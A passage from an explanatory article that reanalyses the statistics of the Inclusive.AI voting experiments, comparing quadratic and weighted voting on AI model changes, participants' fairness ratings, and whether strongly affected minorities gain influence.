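| Add flags or tags | 25.8 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 23.4 |
| Total | 90.2 | 84.0 | 93.3 | 92.8 |
| **Image study, round 2 (blind, US)** | | | | |
| Keep current model | 12.1 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
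| Use additional user information | 21.0 | 21.0 | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Track and apply user preferences | 28.2 | 32.1 | 36.3 | **38.1** |
| Add flags or tags | **33.2** | **34.4** | **40.7** | 22.3 |
| Total | 94.5 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| **Political video study (US)** | | | | |
| Keep current model | 8.1 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 14.0 |
| More specific facts | **43.0** | **32.7** | **39.4** | **40.4** |
| User feedback loop | 15.2 | 21.9 | 19.0 | 18.8 |
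| Analyze emotions and sentiment | 26.0 | 30.8 | 29.3 | 24.2 |
| Total | 92.4 | 97.3 | 99.6 | 97.3 |

Under every rule, most voters wanted the model to change. Keeping the current model came last in 11 of the 12 arms and averaged 10% to 13% of the tokens in each round. The exception was the quadratic arm with equal power in round 1, where it beat "use additional user information" by 0.3 points. Participants from the Global South preferred tracking user preferences in all four arms, and debate viewers preferred more specific facts in all four. The 75 blind voters were almost evenly split between their two favorites, tracking preferences (33.5% on average) and adding tags (32.7%).

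### Testing the image study for an effect

Voters within each arm disagreed a lot, so the arms would have differed somewhat even if the rules had no effect. To check whether the differences were larger than chance would produce, the team used a multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA), which compares groups on several numbers at once, here the four token shares on each ballot.

The test finds the combination of the four shares that best separates the two groups of voters, and Pillai's trace measures how well it separates them. With two groups, the trace is the proportion of the variation in the combination that group membership accounts for. It ranges from 0, when the groups have identical averages, to 1, when the combination separates them perfectly. Because the test uses the data to choose the best combination, the trace is usually above 0 even when the voting rule makes no difference.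 With samples of this size, chance alone would give an average of about 0.04 in round 1 and 0.055 in round 2.

The p-value is the probability of getting a trace at least this large if the rule had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In their 2026 article, Sharma and colleagues report these results:

| | Round 1: trace | Round 1: p | Round 2: trace | Round 2: p |
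|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting method, tested alone | 0.110 | 0.02 | 0.058 | 0.37 |
| Token division, tested alone | 0.026 | 0.63 | 0.055 | 0.40 |
| Voting method, with interaction term | 0.076 | 0.11 | 0.058 | 0.39 |
| Token division, with interaction term | 0.009 | 0.92 | 0.114 | 0.08 |
| Interaction of the two | 0.009 | 0.93 | 0.080 | 0.22 |

Only the effect of the voting method in round 1 passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. The team then ran a separate regression for each option to see which ones' support differed between the voting methods. "Use additional user information" got 11 percentage points less under quadratic voting, about 15% of the tokens compared with 27% under weighted voting. Tags gained 4 points and tracking preferences gained 2, while support for the current model barely changed.

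The 11-point drop is fairly convincing on its own. The published standard deviations imply a standard error (the typical sampling error in such a difference) of about 3.3 points, less than a third of the drop. The true effect in this population could plausibly be from 5 to 18 points.

But the team also ran the same kind of test on token division, and tested both factors again in the second round. Even if neither factor had any effect, there would be about a 9% chance that at least one of the four tests gave a p-value this low. Among blind voters, the same option got only 2 points less under quadratic voting, with a plausible range from a 10-point fall to a 6-point rise. The effect may be real only in the first group, or chance may have exaggerated a smaller effect in round 1.

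The round 1 result is also no longer statistically significant when the team adds an interaction term, which lets the effect of the voting method depend on how the tokens were divided. The p-value rises from 0.02 to 0.11. In the interim report, Sharma and colleagues suspect that a larger sample would make the effect significant here too.

This is a reasonable suspicion, because the larger model asks a narrower question. The team coded equal power as 1 and 20/80 power as 0. With that coding, the p-value for the voting method compares quadratic with weighted voting only among people in the 20/80 arms, 49 of the 102 voters. The drop for "use additional user information" was about 13 points in those arms and 10 points in the equal arms, and the interaction has a p-value of 0.93. There is thus no sign that the effect depended on token division, and the simpler test is the better guide. (The interim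 report's table gives the interaction a p-value of 0.637, apparently copied from another row. The 2026 article corrects it.)

The team's second claim about the larger model is that token division "significantly affects the voting outcome" among blind voters. Its p-value is 0.08, above the usual threshold, and the comparison covers only the 36 people in the weighted arms. Tags fell from 41% with equal power to 22% with 20/80 power, the largest gap between any two arms that differ in only one respect.

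This fall is hard to explain as a response to the rule. In the model described earlier, a voter's best percentage split is the same whether they have 4 tokens or 400, so unequal holdings give them no reason to change it. Sharma and colleagues conclude that token division matters more under weighted voting than under quadratic voting, and say their MANOVA supports this, but the relevant test is the interaction, which has a p-value of 0.22.

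### Whether different rules produced different winners

An organizer who gives everyone the same number of tokens can compare just the two arms with equal tokens in each round. In those arms, quadratic and weighted voting both gave the largest average share to tracking preferences in round 1, tags in round 2 and more specific facts in round 3. Second place in round 1 went to tags under quadratic voting but to "use additional user information" under weighted voting. This difference would matter to a developer who planned to adopt the two most popular changes.

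Only the weighted 20/80 arm among blind voters had a different leader from the rest of its round, with tracking preferences first instead of tags. But average shares don't reliably show the official result in that arm, because about four of its 18 voters controlled the count.

Average shares and official totals are certain to give the same order only in the weighted arms with equal power. Unequal power can change the order, and so can taking square roots.

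The interim report charts the official results of the image study but doesn't name the winners in the surrounding text. The 2026 article replaces this chart with a plot of average shares. The claim about different winners could still be true of the official totals, most plausibly because of large token holders in the 20/80 arms. OpenAI's summary of the project in its 2024 review of the grant program mentions how participants perceived the voting methods but not any change in the winner.

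Even if the official winners differed, the voting rule might not be the reason. Each arm made only one collective decision, so the image study has just four winners to compare in each round. Among blind voters, the two leading options were nearly tied overall. If four groups each choose between two equally popular options, all four will agree only one time in eight. Different winners would therefore be likely in round 2 even if the rules had no effect.

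The leads were also very small. In nine of the twelve arms, including all eight in the image study, a single voter could have put the runner-up ahead in average share by moving a full budget to it from the leader. Tracking preferences led in all four arms of round 1, which is stronger evidence that voters favored it than a lead in any one arm would be. The results for tags among blind voters lack this consistency.

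### Parties and large token holders in the political video study

For the political video study, Sharma and colleagues do not report testing whether token shares differed between quadratic and weighted voting. Their significant results for the voting method concern what participants thought of the process.

With both token divisions combined, no option's average share differed by more than 3 points between quadratic and weighted voting. More specific facts, for example, got 38% under quadratic voting and 40% under weighted voting. The difference for facts has a standard error of about 5 points, so the study could have missed an effect of 10 points in either direction. The results therefore don't rule out an effect of the voting method, but they provide no evidence that it changed the ranking of the options.

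In the paper, the team concludes that when holdings were unequal, early adopters with 80% of the power "influenced outcomes" by narrowing the gap between the feedback loop and the analysis of emotions. In a longer manuscript of the same study, Sharma and colleagues write more cautiously that these voters "may have influenced" the outcome.

The gap in average shares was narrower with 20/80 power than with equal power. Under quadratic voting, it was 10.7 points with equal power and 8.9 with 20/80 power. Under weighted voting, it was 10.3 and 5.4 points. But these averages count every participant equally, so they can't be used to tell whether large token holders pulled the result toward their own preferences. The narrower gap means only that people in the 20/80 arms, most of whom had few tokens, divided their tokens slightly differently from people in the equal-power arms.

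Nearly all of the narrowing comes from the feedback loop, which got about 3 points more in the 20/80 arms. That difference is roughly one standard error, so chance could easily explain it. To test the claim, the team would need to compare the official totals with the totals the same ballots would have produced if every voter had held the same number of tokens.

The top of the ballot changed more. Under quadratic voting, more specific facts led analysis of emotions by 17 points when voters had equal power, but by only 2 points with 20/80 power. The share for facts fell by 10 points, but support for facts varied so much among voters in both arms that this is only about 1.4 standard errors. Under weighted voting, the lead was instead slightly larger in the 20/80 arm. Neither change supports much of a general conclusion about concentrated power.

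Political party was somewhat more clearly associated with the votes than the voting rule was. In a regression that controlled for the voting method, Republicans put fewer tokens than Democrats on the option for more specific facts (p = 0.084) and more on the feedback loop (p = 0.054). The paper doesn't report the size of these differences. Neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and they are not independent, because a voter who puts fewer tokens on facts has more left for other options.

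The sample included about 25 Republicans and 58 Democrats, so the regression could detect only a large party difference. Debate viewers had asked for fact-checking in their discussions, so some Republicans may have taken "more specific facts" to mean corrections of their candidate. The vote cannot confirm this, because the option did not specify which facts the model would add or who would check them. An organizer worried about party differences would learn more by asking voters what they thought each option meant.

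### Missing tokens and other limits of the tests

In the 2026 article, Sharma and colleagues explain that the platform divides each voter's power among the options they choose, so each arm's shares should add up to 100%. The totals range from 84% to 100%, and neither paper explains why. Blank ballots cannot account for all of the shortfall, because the 16% missing from the quadratic 20/80 arm in round 1 equals 3.8 voters' full budgets, which is not a whole number of voters. Either someone's ballot was partly missing or there is an error in the calculation.

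The missing tokens matter most in round 1, where the share missing differs between the methods the team compared, at about 13% in the quadratic arms and 7% in the weighted arms. Under quadratic voting, the gains and losses of the four options add up to a loss of almost 6 points. They should cancel out, since a token taken from one option must go to another.

One possible correction for the missing tokens is to rescale each arm's shares to 100%. The drop for "use additional user information" is then still 11 points, while the gains rise to about 6 points for tags and 4 for tracking preferences. Rescaling assumes that the missing tokens would have been distributed like the others. If they belonged mainly to people who wanted the model to use more information about them, the real drop would be smaller.

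The gaps also affect the MANOVA. If every ballot had added up to 100%, any three shares would have determined the fourth, and the test could have used only three. The published results show that it used all four. The significant result in round 1 may therefore partly reflect how many tokens were missing under each method rather than which options people preferred.

Even complete token shares would not be directly comparable between the two methods. If a single ballot matched the rescaled averages in round 1, converting its quadratic tokens into votes would reduce the difference for "use additional user information" from 11 points to about 7. Calculating the correct figure would require individual ballots, because taking the square root of an average gives a different result from averaging the square roots.

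The tests also treat voters as independent, but voters in the image study shared a forum with others in their arm, so the p-values may be too low. A future study could set up several forums for each rule and check whether results differed more between rules than between forums with the same rule.

Recounting the existing ballots could solve some of these problems with less work. The 2026 article links to the research data on the Open Science Framework, a public repository. If those files include the individual ballots and each voter's token holdings, a researcher could count every ballot under both methods, with equal and then unequal tokens. Any change in the winner would then come from the counting alone, since the voters and their ballots would be the same.

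The researcher could also draw thousands of random electorates from the people in each arm and record how often each option won. If tags won 60% of the electorates drawn from one arm and 55% from another, a different official winner in those two arms would be very weak evidence that the voting rule changed the decision. Rates of 95% and 10% would be much stronger evidence, although with about 20 voters per arm, the researcher would still need to repeat the experiment with new people.

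## Measuring whether participants found the vote fair

People are more likely to accept a decision they dislike if they think the vote was fair. An organizer might therefore prefer the method that voters find fairer, even if the winner would be the same. Participants in both Inclusive.AI experiments generally rated the process highly. Dividing the tokens equally clearly improved some of their ratings, but the evidence that quadratic voting did so is much weaker.

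### What the survey asked

Participants in the image study rated the whole experience from 1 to 7. Sharma and colleagues report an average of 6.2 for whether it was "enjoyable or meaningful" and 5.8 for whether participants would trust the process to handle stereotypes in line with public consensus. About 46% strongly agreed with the first statement and 25% with the second, so people seem to have enjoyed the process more than they trusted it.

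They also rated 13 statements about the vote on a scale from 1 to 5, which Sharma and colleagues list in their interim report. Three are about the process as a whole: that it was decisive, that it was good at maintaining order, and that it was "better than any other form of government". The other ten are about the voting method and the division of tokens. They include whether the method was fair, whether it gave the participant a meaningful voice, and whether the division of power could lead to unexpected outcomes. (One statement, about being able to help shape generative AI, appears twice in the list.)

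Finally, the team adapted questions from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project in which experts rate countries on how democratic they are. The questions formed ten scales. Five cover electoral, liberal, participatory, deliberative and egalitarian democracy. The other five cover political equality, civil liberties, the rule of law, judicial constraints on the executive, and participation in civil society.

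Some of these ideas carry over to an online vote. Participants could judge whether everyone had an equal say, or whether people gave reasons for their views in the discussion. Judicial constraints are much harder to apply because they depend on whether the government obeys the courts and whether the courts are independent, and a one-hour vote about an image generator involves no government or courts.

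Participants may have taken the "executive" to be OpenAI and asked themselves whether anything would make the company behave well. The interim report contains a hint of this, since people who trusted OpenAI to act when something went wrong with its AI also tended to see more rule of law in the vote. The correlation was 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Even on this reading, OpenAI was equally free to ignore the vote in every arm, and the counting method could not change anyone's civil liberties. These two scales are still useful as a check on the others, because if quadratic and weighted voters rated them differently, the likely explanation is chance or a general feeling about the process.

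### Ratings in the image study

The team used regressions to compare the ratings. Each coefficient is the difference between two groups' average ratings, in points on the five-point scale. The table lists the effects that Sharma and colleagues highlight in the 2026 article. A plus sign marks a result they interpret as a higher rating.

| | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|
| **Quadratic compared with weighted voting** | | |
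| The voting method was fair | +0.39 | 0.037 |
| The process was good at maintaining order | +0.33 | 0.031 |
| Political equality | +0.26 | 0.058 |
| Liberal democracy | −0.21 | 0.059 |
| Participatory democracy | −0.22 | 0.044 |
| Civil liberties | −0.20 | 0.022 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | −0.21 | 0.081 |
| **Equal compared with 20/80 power** | | |
| The process was decisive | +0.43 | <0.001 |
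| The process was good at maintaining order | +0.31 | 0.046 |
| The division of power could lead to unexpected outcomes | −0.97 | <0.001 |
| Electoral democracy | +0.28 | 0.001 |

Quadratic voters found their method fairer by about 0.4 points. Judging from the p-value, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about three quarters of a point. Quadratic voters also gave lower ratings on four of the V-Dem scales, which counts against the conclusion that quadratic voting made the process seem more democratic. But these four results overlap. V-Dem's own measure of liberal democracy in a country includes civil liberties and judicial constraints, so lower ratings on all three are not three separate pieces of evidence.

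The article's coefficients match those in the interim report to four decimal places, although the article has six fewer participants. Either those six had not answered these questions or the article reuses the older results. Only the p-value for political equality differs, which was 0.068 in the interim report.

The published coefficients for decisiveness and order are negative, yet Sharma and colleagues describe them as improvements. This would make sense if a higher number meant a worse rating on these two questions. The World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, words similar statements as criticisms, saying that democracies are indecisive and that they are not good at maintaining order. The team may have used wording like this or scored the answers in reverse.

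The correlations in the interim report support this explanation. Participants who trusted AI to be fair tended to rate every other favorable statement about the vote higher, but this trust correlated negatively with the ratings for decisiveness (−0.18) and order (−0.11), as if those two statements were complaints. These participants also tended to give higher ratings on all ten V-Dem scales, so negative coefficients on those scales probably do mean lower ratings. Before reanalyzing the data, it would still be worth checking the scoring against the questionnaire in the article's supplement.

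### Quadratic voting and equal power together

The team also tested whether the effect of quadratic voting depended on how tokens were divided. The interaction was 0.62 points (p = 0.003) for the statement that the method gave participants a meaningful voice, and 0.60 points (p = 0.033) for deliberative democracy.

An interaction of 0.62 means that the difference in ratings between quadratic and weighted voting was 0.62 points more favorable to quadratic voting under equal power than under 20/80 power. It does not mean that quadratic voting raised the rating by 0.62 points. For example, if quadratic voting lowered the rating by 0.2 points relative to weighted voting under 20/80 power, it raised it by about 0.4 points under equal power.

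One would expect the opposite, because quadratic voting takes square roots, which reduces the advantage of large token holders. It should therefore do most for people's sense of having a voice when holdings are unequal.

Participants may have responded more to an impression of equality than to how their votes were counted. One quadratic voter wrote that the vote "treated everyone equally and no one had special influence". That comment describes the equal distribution of tokens better than the square-root rule for converting tokens into votes, and a weighted voter with equal power could have written the same thing.

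### Correcting for the number of questions

The 13 statements and ten scales give 23 outcomes, and with so many, some differences will look significant by chance. If the voting method had no effect on any of them and the answers were unrelated, there would still be a 69% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests:

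0.05 / 23 ≈ 0.0022

None of the effects of quadratic voting comes close to passing this threshold, and the p-value for fairness is about 17 times the threshold. The effects of equal power on decisiveness, unexpected outcomes and electoral democracy do pass. The interaction for voice narrowly fails.

One could argue for an even lower threshold of about 0.0007, because the team ran 69 tests, covering the voting method, the token division and their interaction. The result for electoral democracy would then probably fail too, but those for decisiveness and unexpected outcomes would still pass.

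The Bonferroni correction is conservative, especially when people who like a process tend to rate everything about it highly, so a result that fails it doesn't prove that quadratic voting had no effect. Four of the 23 outcomes had p-values below 0.05 for the voting method, whereas chance alone would produce about one on average.

Of those four ratings, however, quadratic voters gave higher ones for fairness and order but lower ones for participatory democracy and civil liberties. The civil liberties result has the lowest p-value, even though the counting method could not have affected civil liberties. It is hard to dismiss that result as chance and still accept the fairness result, which has weaker statistical support.

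The findings about equal power are more convincing. People in the 20/80 arms scored almost a point higher on expecting the division of power to produce surprising outcomes. An organizer who wants to give extra tokens to a strongly affected minority should consider that other voters may trust the vote less as a result.

Participants might react differently if some voters got extra tokens for a good reason. In the experiments, the large token holders had no obvious claim to more power. Sharma and colleagues also don't report separate ratings for large and small holders. Four fifths of the voters in the 20/80 arms had few tokens, so the lower ratings may have come mainly from them.

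### Ratings in the political video study

Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *From Experts to the Public*, a longer manuscript on the political video study, conclude that quadratic voting improved perceptions of liberal democracy and political equality. The manuscript includes the coefficients for both, which the later conference paper omits. This is how they compare with the image study:

| Effect of quadratic voting | Image study | Political video study |
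|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | −0.21 (p = 0.059) | +0.25 (p = 0.036) |
| Political equality | +0.26 (p = 0.058) | +0.49 (p = 0.037) |

The two studies' results for liberal democracy contradict each other. The average effect, weighted by precision, is almost exactly zero. Quadratic voting could have had opposite effects in the two studies, since the participants and the subject of the vote were different. "Liberal democracy" may also mean too little in this setting for people to rate it consistently.

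The two experiments' results for political equality agree, with a weighted average of about 0.3 points (p ≈ 0.007). This is the best evidence in either experiment that quadratic voting makes a vote seem more equal, but it would still fail the corrected threshold, and nobody singled out this scale before seeing the data.

Equal power had a larger effect on political equality in the political video study, at 0.81 points (p < 0.001). This is the result one would most expect, since the scale concerns whether people have equal influence. Oddly, Sharma and colleagues report no significant effect on the same scale in the image study, though they did find one on electoral democracy.

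Debate viewers also rated whether the division of power would *not* lead to unexpected outcomes, so a positive coefficient means less worry. Quadratic voting raised the rating by 0.48 points (p = 0.013) and equal power raised it by 0.40 (p = 0.038). The interaction between the two was 1.15 (p = 0.002).

Because the four arms were of similar size, these coefficients can be used to estimate how the arms compared. The quadratic arm with equal power averaged about one point higher than the other three arms, whose averages were within about 0.2 points of one another. Neither quadratic voting nor equal power seems to have helped much without the other. In the image study, by contrast, equal power reduced this worry by almost a point with the two voting methods combined.

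An "unexpected" outcome is also not necessarily unfair. If 40 blind users outvoted 60 sighted ones on face descriptions, most people would probably be surprised, but an organizer might want quadratic voting to make that result possible. High ratings on this question show that participants thought the vote would be predictable, which is only part of what makes a vote fair.

The conference paper gives another set of averages as evidence that most participants were satisfied with the process, but the longer manuscript presents them as averages of the answers to the question about maintaining order.

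| Arm in the political video study | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Quadratic voting, equal power | 3.89 |
| Quadratic voting, 20/80 power | 4.17 |
| Weighted voting, equal power | 3.96 |
| Weighted voting, 20/80 power | 3.93 |

Quadratic voting with equal power has the lowest average here, but in the image study, participants with the same combination gave the highest ratings for order. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless write in the manuscript's discussion that quadratic voting was particularly effective at maintaining order. When the arms are combined by voting method, the averages are 4.03 for quadratic and 3.95 for weighted voting, a negligible difference. If answers varied about as much as in the image study, even the gap between the highest and lowest arms would be about one standard error.

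Political party may have mattered too. Republicans rated the process 0.52 points higher than Democrats did on whether it allowed them to help shape generative AI (p = 0.007). This is encouraging because Republicans made up only about a fifth of the voters, but the difference also fails the corrected significance threshold.

People's general attitudes probably also influenced the ratings. Participants with more trust in AI companies saw the process as more deliberative (correlation 0.44), as did those who gave higher answers to questions about AI's risks (0.51). This may be because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Random assignment should spread such people across the arms, so they shouldn't bias the comparisons much, but they would still inflate the overall averages, which were high.

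### What participants compared the vote with

Each participant used only one voting method, so when they rated it as fair, they were presumably comparing it with elections or surveys they remembered, not with the methods in the other arms. One debate viewer wanted something similar for presidential elections because "there usually isn't an all-or-nothing choice in life". Another liked giving percentages better than ranking the options, and a third said that weighting made the decision easier.

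In these comments, participants praised being able to divide their votes among several options. Every arm allowed this, so the comments provide little evidence about whether people prefer quadratic to weighted voting. The ratings can't show whether people prefer either method to one person, one vote, because no arm used it.

The same problem affects Sharma and colleagues' broader claim in the 2026 article that a process like theirs can increase satisfaction and equity compared with leaving decisions to a small group such as an AI company. That may well be true, but no participants rated a decision that a company had made alone.

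*How Voting Rules Impact Legitimacy* (Hausladen et al., 2024) allows more direct comparisons because each of its 120 participants used four voting methods: majority voting, combined approval voting (marking options as good, neutral or bad), range voting (scoring each option), and a version of the Borda count, which gives points for rankings. Participants voted on colors and on questions about COVID-19, then rated how legitimate each method was.

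On the political questions, people with clear preferences found the more expressive methods more legitimate than majority voting. The experiment did not include quadratic voting, but it suggests that the appeal of a detailed ballot depends on the subject and on how clear voters' preferences are, so the Inclusive.AI ratings might not apply to other votes.

Participants may also have given generous ratings because the team paid them and they knew they were taking part in research. The image study recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, who may have been reluctant to criticize the team's platform. These influences could raise ratings in every arm, leaving less room for differences between arms.

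Participants also had little to lose, since the votes were not binding. In the political video study, many may not have known the result when they rated the process, because they had 24 hours to finish after signing in and voting stayed open for 48. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether people would accept losing a vote.

In a better test, researchers would tell participants the result, then ask whether they accept it as a fair basis for changing the model. They would compare the answers of people whose option lost under each voting method. They would choose this as their single main question before collecting data, so they would not need to correct for testing 23 outcomes.

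The researchers would need more participants, however. The published fairness result implies that answers varied with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With that much variation, a study needs around 150 people per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.4-point difference. The image study had fewer than 90 per method. Comparing only people whose option lost would require around 150 such people per method, and so considerably more voters overall.

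## Testing whether a strongly affected minority gains

People can find a vote fair even if it does nothing for a strongly affected minority. In their 2026 article on the image study, Sharma and colleagues go beyond perceived fairness and claim that the method gave marginalized participants "significantly more" influence over the design of AI than one person, one vote would have. The experiment couldn't show this, because no arm used one person, one vote and every voter belonged to one of the marginalized groups.

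### Why the Inclusive.AI votes don't settle it

Sharma and colleagues may have meant the weighted arms, since elsewhere in the article they call weighted voting a "traditional democratic aggregation". But the clearest difference between the quadratic and weighted arms was that the option to use more information about the user got fewer tokens in round 1. That is a change in which option people supported, and it doesn't show that marginalized people gained influence.

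Marginalized people as a group could not gain influence in the Inclusive.AI experiments because they cast all the votes under every rule. Everyone in round 1 came from the Global South, and everyone in round 2 was blind. Quadratic voting could move influence among these voters, but there was no unaffected majority for them to gain it from.

Pooling the two rounds wouldn't create a useful test either. Across all 177 voters, tracking user preferences got about 33% of the tokens on average and tags got 28%. Blind voters also favored tracking preferences, by a fraction of a point. Because both groups favored the same option, the result can't show which voting rule protects the smaller group.

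The political video study had a mixed electorate drawn from US internet users. Republicans were a minority in it, and they leaned more toward adding a user feedback loop than Democrats did. That option came third in average token share in all four arms. But nothing indicates that the description of a debate mattered more to Republicans than to anyone else, so this result is little evidence of whether a strongly affected minority gains.

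Neither paper reports how much each voter stood to lose. The image study gives a rough clue by reporting how often participants used tools like ChatGPT and DALL·E. About half used them almost daily, while roughly one in ten had used them once or twice at most, although recruitment required participants to use such tools. Someone who never generates images probably has less at stake, though they may still mind how the model portrays people like them. In the political video study, Sharma and colleagues asked how personally relevant participants found language models. They compared the answers with ratings of the process, but not with how people voted.

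The idea behind the claim is still plausible, because when several issues share a budget, a small group that cares mostly about one of them can outspend a larger group on that issue if the larger group cares about many. Participants also said they could express how strongly they felt. In the image study, one person described sharing an opinion "with different levels of preferences", and another thought quadratic voting "allows the minority to receive points". A debate viewer liked being able to have "stronger opinions on some issues". These comments show that people understood the purpose of the method, but they don't show that a minority won anything.

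Sharma and colleagues also warn that quadratic voting may overrepresent small groups relative to their share of the population. Any rule that lets 20 people defeat 80 would do this, and whether it is a fault depends on how much each side has at stake. If a feature matters five times as much to each of the 20 as to each of the 80, the minority has 100 units at stake against 80 and should win. If it matters only three times as much, the minority has 60 and should lose. A useful experiment therefore has to record both when a minority wins and whether it had more at stake in total.

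### Experiments in which a minority could win

Casella and colleagues created such conditions in a laboratory to test the storable votes described earlier. They ran 11 sessions with 167 participants at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton. In most sessions, a majority of three and a minority of two voted on two proposals, and the two sides always wanted opposite results. The computer gave each person a value from 1 to 100 for getting their way on a proposal, and the researchers paid them according to the values they won. Each person had one regular vote per proposal and two bonus votes to use on either.

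Under majority rule, the minority would have lost every time. With storable votes, it sometimes won:

| | Proposals the minority won | Minority member's payoff as a share of a majority member's |
|---|---|---|
| 3 against 2, values differ within each group | about 15% | 16–20% |
| 5 against 4, values differ within each group | about 23% | 30% |
| 3 against 2, everyone in a group has the same value | 20–25% | 33–45% |

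These victories lowered total payoffs when values differed within each group. On a scale where 0 is the expected result of a coin toss and 100 is the best possible result, total payoffs were almost 10 points lower than under majority voting, compared with a predicted loss of 4. When everyone in a group had the same value, total payoffs were about 2 points higher, compared with a predicted gain of 7. The two cases differ because differences between individuals tend to average out, so the larger group usually has more at stake in total. When all members of a group share the same value, the smaller group more often has the larger total stake.

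Participants often failed to choose the best strategy, but they tended to cast more votes when a proposal was worth more to them. Casella and colleagues think this was enough to bring the results close to what theory predicted.

The experiment shows that a shared budget can help a permanent minority, but it differs from the case of blind users. Storable votes don't use a square root, and the values for both groups came from the same range, so minority members did not have more at stake on average.

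Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, used survey responses to simulate elections in which each voter had one bonus vote. When the minority's preferences were particularly intense, it had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest, and when it did, total welfare rose 85–95% of the time. When both sides cared equally, the bonus vote's effect was smaller and less consistent, but still positive on balance.

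### Quadratic voting on four California propositions

The closest test of quadratic voting itself is the one that Casella and Sanchez ran with Californians in 2016. They chose four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that year's ballot:

- allow bilingual classes in public schools again
- make police check the immigration status of people who commit an infraction and report undocumented immigrants to federal authorities
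- make teachers work five years instead of two before getting tenure
- require voters to approve public infrastructure projects costing more than $2 billion.

A pilot with 94 people had helped the researchers avoid propositions that would pass or fail by a landslide. In the main survey, participants first said how they would vote on each of four propositions, which gave the result under majority voting. They then divided 100 points among the propositions according to how important each was to them.

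Participants then voted by one of two methods. After exclusions, 313 people used the simplified quadratic ballot described earlier, and 306 had a regular vote on each proposition and one bonus vote. To encourage people to vote seriously, the researchers promised $250 to an organization supporting any proposition that passed.

Casella and Sanchez measured total welfare by adding up the points that people had given to the propositions on which they got their way. They then calculated how much of the possible benefit each voting method achieved:

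Share of possible benefit = (W − R) / (W* − R)

Here W is the welfare from the actual result, R is the expected welfare if a coin toss decided each proposition, and W* is the welfare if the side with more points always won. A share of 100% means that the side that cared more in total won every proposition.

In the original samples, neither method changed any result. The immigration proposition came closest to changing, failing by 136 votes to 130 under majority voting and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. But each sample provides only one set of results, which is weak evidence of how the method would usually perform.

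Casella and Sanchez therefore simulated more electorates by drawing 313 people at random from the quadratic sample, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and counting their votes. They did this 10,000 times, then did the same with the 306 people who had a bonus vote.

| | Quadratic sample | Bonus-vote sample |
|---|---|---|
| Electorates in which a minority won at least one proposition | 35% | 35% |
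| Share of possible benefit under majority voting | 95% | 72% |
| Share of possible benefit under the tested method | 98% | 80% |
| Electorates with a minority win in which total welfare fell | 36% | 28% |

With quadratic voting, about 13 of every 100 electorates did worse than under majority voting, about 22 got a different result that was at least as good, and 65 got the same result. The average gain was small and not statistically significant. There was little room for improvement in the quadratic sample because the side with more voters nearly always had more points. The main exceptions were immigration, where the minority had more points in 18% of electorates, and bilingual education, where it had more in 12%.

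The samples differed, so the two columns don't show which method is better. Casella and Sanchez therefore combined the samples and simulated voting under several assumptions about behavior. On average, a minority won at least one proposition in 34% of electorates under quadratic voting and 18% with a bonus vote. The share of possible benefit was 97% under quadratic voting, 94% with a bonus vote, and 90% under majority voting. Again, the differences in average benefit were not significant.

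They also simulated people who used their quadratic or bonus votes at random. This produced the same average welfare as majority voting, so any benefit depends on people putting their votes where they care most. In the original quadratic sample, averaged over the assumptions about behavior, the share of minority wins that came with a welfare loss fell from 31% to 18% when people also had a regular vote on every proposition. But the share of electorates with any minority win also fell, from 30% to 19%.

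These results support the basic case for quadratic voting with a shared budget, because minorities won fairly often and total welfare did not fall on average. However, "minority" here means whichever side had fewer voters on a proposition. Everyone also had 100 points, so the measure, like a fixed budget of tokens, leaves out how much each person had at stake overall.

### Being affected is different from feeling strongly

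The immigration proposition, under which the police would report undocumented immigrants, shows why preference intensity is a poor substitute for stakes. In the bonus-vote sample, 125 people supported it and 129 opposed it, but the supporters gave it more points, so by Casella and Sanchez's measure it should have passed. Undocumented immigrants had the most to lose but could not vote in a state election. Giving more weight to strong preferences would have helped the proposition's supporters instead.

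People who have a vote can also fail to use it to protect their interests. Blind users of an app may not know that the model can describe faces, or that it left something out of a description. Others may have complained before without result and no longer expect a vote to help. If they spend their tokens on something that seems more achievable, the count will suggest that they don't care about faces.

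Some affected people won't vote. In the earlier example, 20 voters who cared about only one issue needed a ballot of at least 17 issues to beat 80 opponents under quadratic voting. If the 20 were blind users facing 80 sighted ones, and half of the blind users didn't vote, the other 10 would need a ballot of at least 65 issues.

A different voting rule may bring some minority voters back. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) tested this in a laboratory where voting was costly. As theory predicted, letting people put several votes on one candidate raised the minority's turnout relative to the majority's, along with its share of the seats. Quadratic voting might have a similar effect if people knew that concentrating their tokens gave them a real chance of winning, but it would not bring in people who never heard about the vote.

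The opposite problem is that unaffected people may also feel strongly. With 20 issues on the ballot and 16 tokens per person, the 20 blind users in the example would win by 80 votes to about 72. But if three sighted users who might never appear in a blind person's photograph cared enough about privacy to put all their tokens against face descriptions, the blind users would lose by 81 to 80.

The economist Tyler Cowen has a broader version of this worry. In a passage Posner quotes in *Tyler Cowen on quadratic voting*, Cowen says he fears the intense preferences of minorities more than he welcomes them. He expects quadratic voting to strengthen groups with such preferences and help them recruit members and raise money. He was writing about votes bought with money, but a group could just as well recruit people for their tokens. An affected minority could also benefit if it were as well organized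 as its opponents.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue in *Democracy and Proportionality* that power should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how much a decision affects their interests. They say that feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to earn more power. On their view, equal votes are right when people have roughly equal stakes, as they may in a general election, but disrespectful when the stakes are very unequal.

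They support this with a theorem about weighted majorities. Let Iᵢ(x) be how well option x serves person i's interests, and Iᵢ(y) how well option y does. The function f allows a gain to count for more if the person is badly off. Each person's vote then has this weight:

Weight = |f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

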